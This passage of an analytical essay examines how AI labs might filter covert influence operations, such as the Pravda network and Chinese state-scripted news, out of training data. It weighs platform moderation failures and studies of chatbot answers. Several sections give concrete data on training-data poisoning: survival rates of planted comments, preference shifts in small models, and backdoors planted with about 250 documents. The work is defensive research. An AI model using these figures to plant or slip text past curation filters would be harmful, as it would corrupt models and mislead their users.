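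An AI lab that blocked every account on such a list would lose the lawyer's writing along with the bots'. The alliance closed Hamilton 68 in December 2018, and its successor tracks only accounts that openly belong to governments and state media. A lab could safely copy that approach, but it would miss the covert operations it set out to filter.

### The New York Post and Hunter Biden's laptop

On October 14, 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Twitter and Facebook restricted a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's personal lawyer, had given the newspaper a copy of the hard drive from a laptop that Hunter Biden had reportedly left at a Delaware repair shop. According to DW's summary of the story, emails on the drive indicated that Hunter Biden had introduced his father to an adviser to Burisma, a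 Ukrainian gas company on whose board he sat. The Biden campaign denied that any such meeting took place.

Both companies had reasons to suspect a "hack-and-leak" operation, in which a government steals documents and passes them to the press through intermediaries. Russian military intelligence had done this to the Democrats in 2016. Amiri (2023) recalls in the Associated Press report *‘Hindsight is 20/20’* that senior officials in Trump's own administration had warned that Russia was trying to damage Biden, and that Giuliani's involvement added to the doubts. Roth had heard "rumors" in meetings with government agencies that a hack-and-leak would involve Hunter Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Twitter executive reveals key information on Hunter Biden censorship decision*.

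Twitter applied its rule against distributing hacked material. It ordered the newspaper to delete its tweets about the story, locked the newspaper's account, and stopped everyone else from posting links to the story, even in private messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that for hours Twitter did not tell users why the links would not work. Twitter then cited the hacked-materials rule and the private email addresses and phone numbers in the story's images. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called blocking links with no explanation "unacceptable", as quoted in TheWrap's *Jack Dorsey*. Facebook did less, sending the story to fact-checkers and showing it to fewer people while it waited for their reply.

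Roth told Congress that he had advised letting people share the story but stopping Twitter's algorithms from recommending it. The hacked-materials rule did not allow for this milder step, so the company applied the rule strictly. Twitter acknowledged the error 24 hours later and then changed the rule, though Amiri writes that the block lasted several days.

The suspicion turned out to be wrong. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Russia had not been behind the reporting and that the company "shouldn't have demoted the story" (Meta, 2024). By March 2022 The Washington Post and The New York Times had accepted that emails from the laptop were real, according to a New York Post headline cited in a House Oversight Committee (2022) letter to Roth. None of this proves the New York Post's charge of corruption, and in 2023 the Associated Press had still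 not verified the story.

Roth argues that the decision was hard at the time. Twitter knew only what the press had reported, the public and Congress had criticised it for doing too little in 2016, and it "isn't obvious" how to respond to a suspected cyberattack on an election. The suspicion was reasonable, as he says, but Twitter treated a resemblance to an earlier hack as evidence of a new one. The newspaper had published under its own name, and readers could take Giuliani's role into account. Alex Stamos, who had by then left Facebook, sensibly told Verdict that platforms could refuse to be the first place where stolen or forged documents appear, but should not step in "once the stories hit the press".

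The rule against hacked material also led to complaints of favouritism, because journalists often rely on documents that someone took without permission. In *Hawley Questions Dorsey Over Twitter Blackout of Hunter Biden Story* (2020), published by his office, Senator Josh Hawley objected that Twitter did not treat all content this way. Amiri found no substantial evidence in the internal documents that the FBI or the Democrats had directed the decision, but many of the newspaper's readers had no reason to assume good faith when Twitter had blocked the link without explanation.

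Meta no longer demotes stories in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers. An AI lab has less excuse than the platforms had for acting against a story because it resembles foreign manipulation. Twitter had to decide within hours, while the story was spreading, whereas a lab can set a doubtful article aside for months and see what investigators find. But if the lab rejects the article too soon, it cannot correct the mistake the next day as Twitter did.

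### Facebook's ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made

On February 8, 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, added the announcement to a page from spring 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*. After consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook had put the claim on a list of falsehoods that also included the claim that vaccines cause autism. It might also remove groups, pages and accounts that kept repeating claims on the list.

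Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made because it judged them false, not because the accounts were inauthentic. A virologist who posted under her own name that the virus looked engineered would have broken the rule, even though she deceived no one about who she was or how many people agreed with her. The rule was also unclear about the theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory studying it, which doesn't imply that the virus was man-made. Yet *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, includes an email to Zuckerberg in which a Facebook employee later described the removals as aimed at the "Wuhan lab leak theory".

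Facebook relied on health authorities to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were false. *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the procedure. When staff noticed a claim spreading, they asked an authority such as the WHO whether it was false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. If the authority answered yes to both, Facebook removed the claim everywhere. This works fairly well for a claim that drinking bleach cures the disease. The origin of the virus was harder to settle this way because the answer depended partly on laboratory records and intelligence that health agencies did not control.

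It is also hard to see how a belief about the origin would cause imminent physical harm, and Facebook apparently never established that it would. In a July 2021 internal email quoted by The Post Millennial, an employee wrote that the company had removed this claim and three others because it was under pressure from the Biden administration and others. Fact-checkers had rated all four false, but Facebook had removed them "even though we didn't have a harm assessment". The employee added, "We shouldn't have done it."

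Facebook withdrew the ban on May 26, after 107 days. Rosen's page cites "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Fortune (2021) noted that the change came as President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the origin. Facebook had accepted that the question was open, which was already true in February, but it cited no finding that the virus was man-made.

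The question remains disputed. By 2023 the FBI and the US Energy Department had judged a laboratory incident likely, while other US agencies disagreed. In July 2026 *Featured Files*, from Senator Rand Paul's office, presented newly released messages as proof that scientists who had publicly ruled out a laboratory origin privately doubted their conclusion. Paul, a Republican, has campaigned on the issue for years, so his office's reading warrants some caution. But even if the virus turns out to be natural, Facebook was wrong to ban the claim, because the evidence had not settled the matter and the people making it were taking part in a real argument.

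The House Judiciary Committee's staff blame pressure from the Biden administration for Facebook's ban on the origin claim. The documents they quote mention "tense conversations" with the White House, but also public pressure, and the staff themselves conclude that the White House mainly cared about vaccines. Facebook seems to have banned the claim partly to look responsive. That June, Zuckerberg told colleagues that when the company compromises its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction, we'll often regret it later". In the 2024 letter, he wrote that the government had been wrong to press Facebook over COVID-19 content, but that the decisions were the company's own and that it would not make some of them again.

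The Oversight Board was more forgiving. It accepted that Meta had no time to consult widely in the worst of the pandemic, and found the policy as a whole proportionate. But it noted that Meta had changed its position on at least two claims, about the origin of the virus and its death rate. It therefore recommended that Meta regularly review each of the roughly 80 banned claims, listen to scientists who disagreed, and define "false" as false on the best evidence available at the last review. It also noted that the public list of claims had no log of changes, so users could not see when a claim was added or removed.

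Meta removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 content between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million after appeals, about 5 percent. It did not review every appeal, and the restored posts were mostly ones that the rules should have allowed. If a moderator correctly applied the ban on man-made claims, the removal did not count as a mistake, though the ban itself was one. Error figures of this kind measure how well staff and software follow a rule, not whether the rule is any good. (Meta has also published its own estimates of mistaken removals.)

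A lab that had copied Facebook's list into its filter in April 2021 would have trained its next model largely on one side of the argument, and the model would have kept that slant after Facebook lifted the ban in May. A cruder filter that matches keywords could remove even more, because it removes comments that defend an institution as well as those that accuse it. Paul's office reports that the US National Institutes of Health used such filters to hide public comments that mentioned the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

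### How an accurate filter makes mostly mistakes

A lab could avoid Facebook's mistake by removing only planted text, without judging whether it is true. But because planted text is rare, even a detector that looks accurate can remove more authentic text than planted text.

Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 political documents, and covert operations wrote 1 percent of them, or 10,000. Its detector catches 90 percent of the planted documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the authentic ones. The lab therefore removes 9,000 planted documents and 19,800 of the 990,000 authentic ones. About 69 percent of the 28,800 documents it removes are authentic.

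This detector leaves 98 percent of authentic documents alone, and a lab might well advertise it as "98 percent accurate". Hamilton 68's makers used the same number for the share of accounts on their list that belonged there. By that measure, the detector does much worse, since only 31 percent of the documents it removes are planted. This share depends heavily on how common planted text is. If covert operations wrote only 0.1 percent of the documents, about 96 percent of the detector's removals would be wrong. If they wrote 1 percent, the lab would have to cut the rate of wrongful flags from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent for half of its removals to be correct.

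The filter reduces the planted share of the corpus from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent and loses only one authentic document in fifty. That is a fair argument for using it if the losses fall evenly, but they may not. Suppose half the authentic documents oppose wind farms and half support them, and the covert operations mostly posed as opponents. A detector trained to recognize planted text will then flag more real opponents than real supporters, much as Hamilton 68's method picked out Americans who sounded like RT. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of the opponents' documents and 1 percent of the supporters', the overall rate is still 2 percent.

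| Documents | Before filtering | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Authentic, opposing wind farms | 495,000 | 14,850 | 480,150 |
| Authentic, supporting wind farms | 495,000 | 4,950 | 490,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 | 971,200 |

The opponents lose 14,850 authentic documents and the supporters 4,950. The opponents' share of the remaining authentic text falls only slightly, from 50 percent to 49.5. The effect on a single argument could be much larger if covert operations had used that argument so often that the detector also flagged most of the sincere documents making it. In either case, the lab could truthfully report an error rate of 2 percent without revealing that the opponents had lost three times as many authentic documents as the supporters.

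## The Pravda network and the attempt to reach chatbots

A lab that wants to filter out planted text without repeating the mistakes of Hamilton 68 needs a target whose deception it can prove. The Pravda network comes closest to meeting that standard. It is a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material, and it is separate from the older Russian site Pravda.ru. Researchers suspect its operators of LLM grooming, or publishing text in bulk in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it.

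### A news network with hardly any readers

The network first came to public notice through *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. VIGINUM started from one French-language site and traced a wider group of 193, which it also called Portal Kombat. The oldest sites, some dating from 2013, covered sport and festivals in Russian and Ukrainian towns, along with some politics. Another 41 appeared between April and December 2022 for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 the operators added five sites for Western countries, and these published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

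None of the sites published original articles. Software copied material from pro-Russian Telegram channels, from Russian news agencies and from official websites, and translated it where necessary. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then a government minister, "The Column".

The sites for Western countries became known as the Pravda network. By early 2025 it had grown from those five sites to 97, including ones named after NATO and Emmanuel Macron, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. It counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled up the average. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of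 the articles counted. It is probably too low because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten together.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight followers. The sites have no search function, and their home pages sometimes fail to scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was software, such as the crawlers that gather pages for search engines and AI training data. It also pointed out that the sites for Western countries appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

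This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The project itself offered two other motives. One is to saturate the web so that people come across the claims somewhere, and the other is to show people the same claim in several places, since repetition makes them more likely to believe it. The timing is also weak evidence, because most of the sites for Ukrainian towns already ran the same way before ChatGPT existed.

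The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes him in its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). But Dougan is known for his own fake news sites, and NewsGuard does not show that he runs Pravda. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but it does not establish that the Pravda network was built for this purpose.

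### Grounds for removal that do not depend on the claims

A lab does not need to know the motive, because the sites mislead any reader, human or machine, by presenting one publisher as dozens of outlets. The deception is narrower than it first appears, since VIGINUM found that the French site displayed its source at the bottom of each article. A careful reader could see that an item came from a particular Telegram channel, but not that the same operator also ran the German, Polish and Spanish sites.

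The evidence for this is unusually good. The five Western sites shared a server address in Russia and the same page code, and four of them were registered on the same day. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes archived copies of two early sites that carried the logo of TigerWeb, a digital agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. VIGINUM had found in 2024 that the company and its directors helped create the network. Outsiders can look up much of this evidence, unlike the login records that only Facebook could see. A lab that excluded these sites could publish its evidence for sceptics to check.

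Its rule could be to exclude any group of sites that a single operator secretly runs and presents as separate outlets. Nobody applying the rule would have to decide who is right about Ukraine. It would apply equally to a pro-Ukrainian network that did the same, and it would remove Pravda's football reports along with its war propaganda. A newspaper chain also publishes identical text on many sites, but it would pass because its ownership is public.

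The rule would remove few opinions from the corpus. The network writes nothing itself, so the views it spreads remain if the original sources are also in the corpus. Some Telegram posts may reach web archives only through Pravda's copies, but a lab that wants those posts can collect them under their authors' names. The filter mainly removes the false impression that outlets in dozens of countries reached the same conclusions.

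NewsGuard argues that blocking the sites is not enough, because the operators keep adding new addresses and the same falsehoods remain available from the original sources. A lab would need to keep updating its list to deal with the new addresses. The original sources are a problem only if the lab wants to remove the claims themselves. A lab that wants to stop one speaker from passing as many can do so while leaving the original sources in its training data.

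### What the tests of chatbots measured

People disagree much more about whether the network affects chatbots than about whether it is deceptive. In its March 2025 test, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although he had not banned it.

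A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put each of 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of those cited them to support the false claim.

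The researchers took five of their questions from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about obscure details found in Pravda stories. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of question. They think the better explanation is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. One example is a ban that did not take place, which most major newspapers have never written about.

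The two results differ partly because the teams used different prompts. A third of NewsGuard's were attempts to extract misinformation, which ordinary users seldom make. The teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together falsehoods that a chatbot repeated and falsehoods that it flagged. This is a little unfair, since NewsGuard's published method counts clear rebuttals separately, but the criticism does apply to answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the two teams' results for the four chatbots they both tested.

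Later and larger studies support the lower figure for most questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated audit that put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when a question came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news about Ukraine. The models still drew on some covert sites and occasionally cited the Pravda network.

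The risk is greater where reliable coverage is missing. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. About 70 percent of the answers on contested or false claims repeated the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28 percent of Claude's and 48 percent of Mistral's presented it as true.

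The evidence therefore suggests that data voids are an important part of the explanation, but they do not rule out grooming. A network that publishes millions of articles will be almost the only source on some subjects, whether or not its operators planned it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps. They doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates everything its sources publish, including stories that Western media also cover.

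The main limitation of these tests for a lab deciding what to train on is that many chatbots search the web as they answer, so the results are weak evidence about training. One answer in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, only weeks before the report came out. The chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search, since training and releasing a model takes far longer than a few weeks. Removing Pravda from the training corpus would not have changed this answer, but blocking the site in the chatbot's search tool would have removed the citation the same day. NewsGuard wrote that propaganda had "infected" AI systems, which blurs the distinction between training and search.

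A chatbot may still agree with a site's claims after the site is blocked from its search results. When GDI's researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the claims was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show an effect. Claude may have encountered the same claims on sites that were not on the list.

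### From the web archive into the model

Researchers have looked less often at training data, where a mistake is harder to undo. The main study, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. The number of pages rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later.

That is rapid growth from almost nothing, but Common Crawl stores about two billion pages in each monthly release. Even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up one page in 50,000. The counts also cover archived pages before any lab has removed duplicates or low-quality text.

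The researchers tested whether such text had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They gave it the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue with the rest. It completed a January 2023 article by RT (formerly Russia Today) almost word for word. The article promoted the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

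The test failed on pages from Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages of one of its sites. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived text is not always used to train the model, which is surely right, since Meta filters what it collects. But while a successful completion is good evidence that a text was in the training data, the failure is only weak evidence that Meta removed the Doppelgänger pages, because models can usually reproduce only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that occurred many times.

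DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab did find that Pravda pages are in the archive and that one model memorised an article from RT. It infers that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That may be true, especially in languages with little other text, but nobody has yet shown it for this network. The audit's clearest Russian example is an article that RT published under its own name, so a filter against covert networks would not have removed it.

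The July 2026 study by Graf and colleagues provides some evidence about what happens to text between the archive and the finished corpus. It concerns comments planted on other people's websites, not whole sites such as Pravda's. The researchers inserted test comments into their own copies of archived pages, without posting anything on the live web, and ran those copies through the kind of extraction and filtering that Olmo 3's engineers used.

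They multiplied three percentages to estimate the chance that a planted comment would survive. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and the later filters passed 5.5 percent of those.

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

If someone planted a comment on every page that had a comment section, about 0.13 percent of all crawled pages would enter the corpus with planted text. A real campaign would reach far fewer pages, and many sites have defences against automated posting that the study could not measure. Still, ordinary curation does not seem to single out planted text. The same filters passed 7.2 percent of genuine comments, not much more than the 5.5 percent of planted ones, and deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived.

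The team then trained small models on text that included planted material favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). When planted text made up a thousandth of its training corpus, it preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time after pretraining, against 52.5 percent for a model trained on clean text. Post-training on clean examples shrank the gap from 19 points to less than three. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

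This is moderately reassuring about the chatbots people use, which have all been through post-training. But these models were tiny by current standards, and they were tested on a preference between carmakers rather than a belief about a war. Pravda's small share of the archive is also not enough reason to dismiss it. When planted text made up one hundred-thousandth of the corpus, it still moved the largest model by 11 points before post-training and by about two afterwards. All of that text pushed the same preference, though, whereas Pravda's articles cover a great many subjects.

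Both DFRLab and Graf and colleagues cite an October 2025 study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model, even one with 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly rose with the size of the model or the corpus. Such a behavior, often called a backdoor, appears only when the user's text contains a particular trigger.

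This finding does not mean that 250 articles could change a model's answers about Ukraine. A backdoor can depend on a trigger that appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so almost no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A claim about biological weapons laboratories, however, appears alongside everything else written on the subject, including many articles that refute it. Labs therefore have good reason to look for rare malicious documents, but the finding gives them little help in judging how much propaganda is too much.

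### Speech that the rule leaves in, and speech it cannot find

A rule against concealed networks would not affect most of the Russian propaganda that chatbots cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of these citations. Most were to Russian state media and institutions that publish openly, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot fully explain them.

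RT and the state news agency TASS do not deceive readers about who is speaking, however misleading their articles are. A lab may have other reasons to exclude them. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, yet The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports an investigation by Reporters Without Borders in which most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. A lab that removes RT for this reason is enforcing a sanction and should say so openly, because calling RT inauthentic would stretch the word to cover any source the lab distrusts. The assistants in the Latvian study rarely identified such sources as state-affiliated, and a label would correct that without deleting anything. (State-written news that appears under another newspaper's name, as in China, is harder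 to classify.)

The rule should also allow posts by real people who repeat what the network publishes. Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon reads the French Pravda site, believes its story about the laboratories, and writes about it on her blog. Her post is mistaken but authentic. An AI company could filter it out by searching for the claim, perhaps using a list such as the 207 false claims NewsGuard attributes to the network, but it would then be judging whether the claim is true.

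Wikipedia presents a similar problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes contributors who steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. Many of these contributors may not have known what the sites were. An AI lab can drop the Pravda page and keep the Wikipedia article, but the corpus will still contain a sentence based on a source the lab has rejected. Wikipedia's editors are better placed than the lab to fix that.

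A lab may not be able to recognise a reworded Pravda article, even though the rule covers it. The American Sunlight Project found identical English articles on several of the network's sites. Ordinary deduplication would reduce those to one, but not if the operators had each copy rewritten. Rewriting hardly matters on a known Pravda site, because a list of addresses is enough to remove every page. But if the text moves to an unknown site, its wording may not show who published it.

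Some developers have language models rewrite web pages to produce cleaner training text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived the rewriting. A lab that filters after rewriting may no longer know which web address a claim came from, so it needs to apply its list of sites before rewriting.

A list of addresses does not help with planted comments, because the website hosting them is usually authentic. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Either measure would be neutral in aim and work against planted text that nobody has identified. But a lab that removed the comments from the small-town blog would lose what the neighbours wrote about the wind farm along with anything an influence operation had added.

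## Chinese state-scripted news in training data

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that both party and commercial newspapers print. This puts the party's words in newspapers that people already read, whereas the operators of the Pravda network had to build their own websites, which hardly anyone visited. Other websites copy the scripted articles, and some copies end up in the archives from which AI labs take their training data.

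Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text from the newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper of six studies that Nature published in May 2026. They call it "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the state has scripted or selected. They avoid the word "propaganda", which most academics would use, because it can serve as a "political cudgel" against opposing media. A lab should avoid the word in its filtering rules too, because two people who disagree about a government can still check whether it wrote an article, but they will probably never agree on whether the article is propaganda.

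### Matching the web against official text

The researchers started with two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had linked, by statistical prediction, to covert scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app the state openly uses to teach the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and to carry approved news from official sources.

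They compared both collections with the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. Software cut every document into overlapping runs of five words and scored pairs of documents from 0 to 1 by their cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same document, this is the number of runs the two documents share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, so two such articles with 400 runs each match if they share at least 80. Two assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

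About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3.3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. The match rate for documents about football and the weather was close to the average.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) repeats the study's figure that official text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts official text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, official text was still about 12 times as common.

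CulturaX was already deduplicated, but most of the matching documents share only some passages with an official article, often next to unrelated material. The two articles in the example above have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11 (80 shared runs out of 720 distinct ones), far below the 0.8 threshold Olmo 3's engineers used for near copies.

### From the corpus to the chatbot

Outsiders cannot search the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of official text, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models supplied the rest nearly word for word. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Many of the phrases are slogans that a model could have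 picked up anywhere, so completing them is weak evidence that a model was trained on whole articles. But the researchers also got commercial models to reproduce randomly chosen passages from scripted news.

To test how state-scripted news affects a model, the researchers chose Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen hardly any of it because its training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies on three sets of documents: scripted news; unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length; and ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding any that resembled the official collections. Each version then had the same short post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the original model's, so an unchanged version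 would score about 50 percent.

After 6,400 scripted articles, the score was almost 80 percent. All three sets shifted the answers in the government's favor, but scripted news shifted them most. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After 64,000 scripted examples, the model answered that China was a democracy and used the phrase "people's democracy". The version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that China was autocratic.

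The experiment may overstate the effect on commercial models. Llama was trained on the official text last, and text that comes late in training probably has more influence. The effect also shrank when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese instead of English. But they found similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

Models draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question. If commercial models had learned from official Chinese news, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. Both answers were shown in one language to hide which was which. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent, or about chance, for questions that were not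 about China. With language models as judges, the figure for questions about China was 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* reports that Chinese companies must keep their models to the party's official narratives. OpenAI and Anthropic are under no such orders. Zuckerman, in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, blames "something far more subtle" than censors' instructions. Direct orders still have a stronger effect, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 99 percent of the questions more favorably to China than GPT-4o did.

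The language gap might also exist because people write more kindly about their own country in their own language, whether or not a government controls the press. The sixth study tested this in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly harsher. Patriotism alone would not produce that pattern, though a correlation across countries cannot rule out every other cause.

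The models in the paper are now old, but Waight and colleagues reran three of the studies on newer ones for a companion website, and the main results held. Every newer model was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language was -0.89, meaning that answers tended to be more favorable where the press was less free. The newer models also completed official phrases much more often than the older ones.

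The researchers do not think any one of their studies is decisive, but they believe state control of the media is the best explanation for all six. I would put it slightly differently: 

the evidence is strong that official text reaches the models and can shift their answers, but weaker on how much of the language gap it explains. Nor is there evidence of a plot. The researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, notes that nothing in the study shows Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

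A favorable tone is also different from a false claim. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot that rejects such falsehoods can still describe China favorably, for example by calling its local elections fair.

### Who is speaking in a copied article

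A lab that blocked government and news sites, much as it could block the Pravda network, would probably miss most of the official text. When the researchers checked the matching documents against government addresses and a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites, only 12.2 percent came from any of them. The list probably missed some sites, but the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction.

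Blocking known government and news sites would do a lot of damage for little benefit. Of every 100,000 Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 1,640 contain a passage matching official text and 7,640 come from those sites, but only about 200 are in both groups. The block would remove about 7,440 documents with no matching passage and leave about 1,440 that have one.

A filter that searched for official wording would find all 1,640, but it would treat everyone who used that wording the same way. Suppose the Publicity Department scripts an article about a party congress. When People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, prints it, readers know who is speaking, and the article is as authentic as one that RT publishes under its own name. When a commercial newspaper prints it as ordinary news, it is inauthentic speech, because readers are wrong about who wrote it. If fifty newspapers do so, readers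 may also think that fifty editors reached the same view.

State-scripted news is much harder to recognise in a chatbot's answer, where a user in Singapore gets the same sentences without the newspaper around them. Some Chinese readers would say that nobody is fooled, because they recognise official prose when they see it, but their experience may not apply to that user.

In a sample of about a million articles from 46 Chinese newspapers, only 5.6 percent appeared to be scripted. The newspapers' own staff wrote the rest, though under censorship, so a commercial newspaper is not a front like the Pravda sites. A lab should therefore remove individual articles and keep the newspaper, which requires evidence about each article. That evidence is a statistical prediction, which is weaker than the server records that tied the Pravda sites together.

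Suppose a nurse in Chengdu copies two paragraphs of the article onto her blog because she agrees with them, and a critic quotes the same paragraphs to mock them. Both posts are authentic, like that of the retired teacher in Lyon who believed the Pravda site, but a filter could remove them because they closely match the official text. The Chinese government also fabricates social media posts, so some apparent citizens are really officials, but a filter can't identify them from the wording alone.

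Removing every match would deprive Chinese-language models of up to 24 percent of the documents that mention certain leaders and institutions, and users would notice. In almost half of the 98 Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics that the researchers examined, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and such tasks often call for official language. Government text can also be useful in itself. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way as state media do.

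### Whether to remove it

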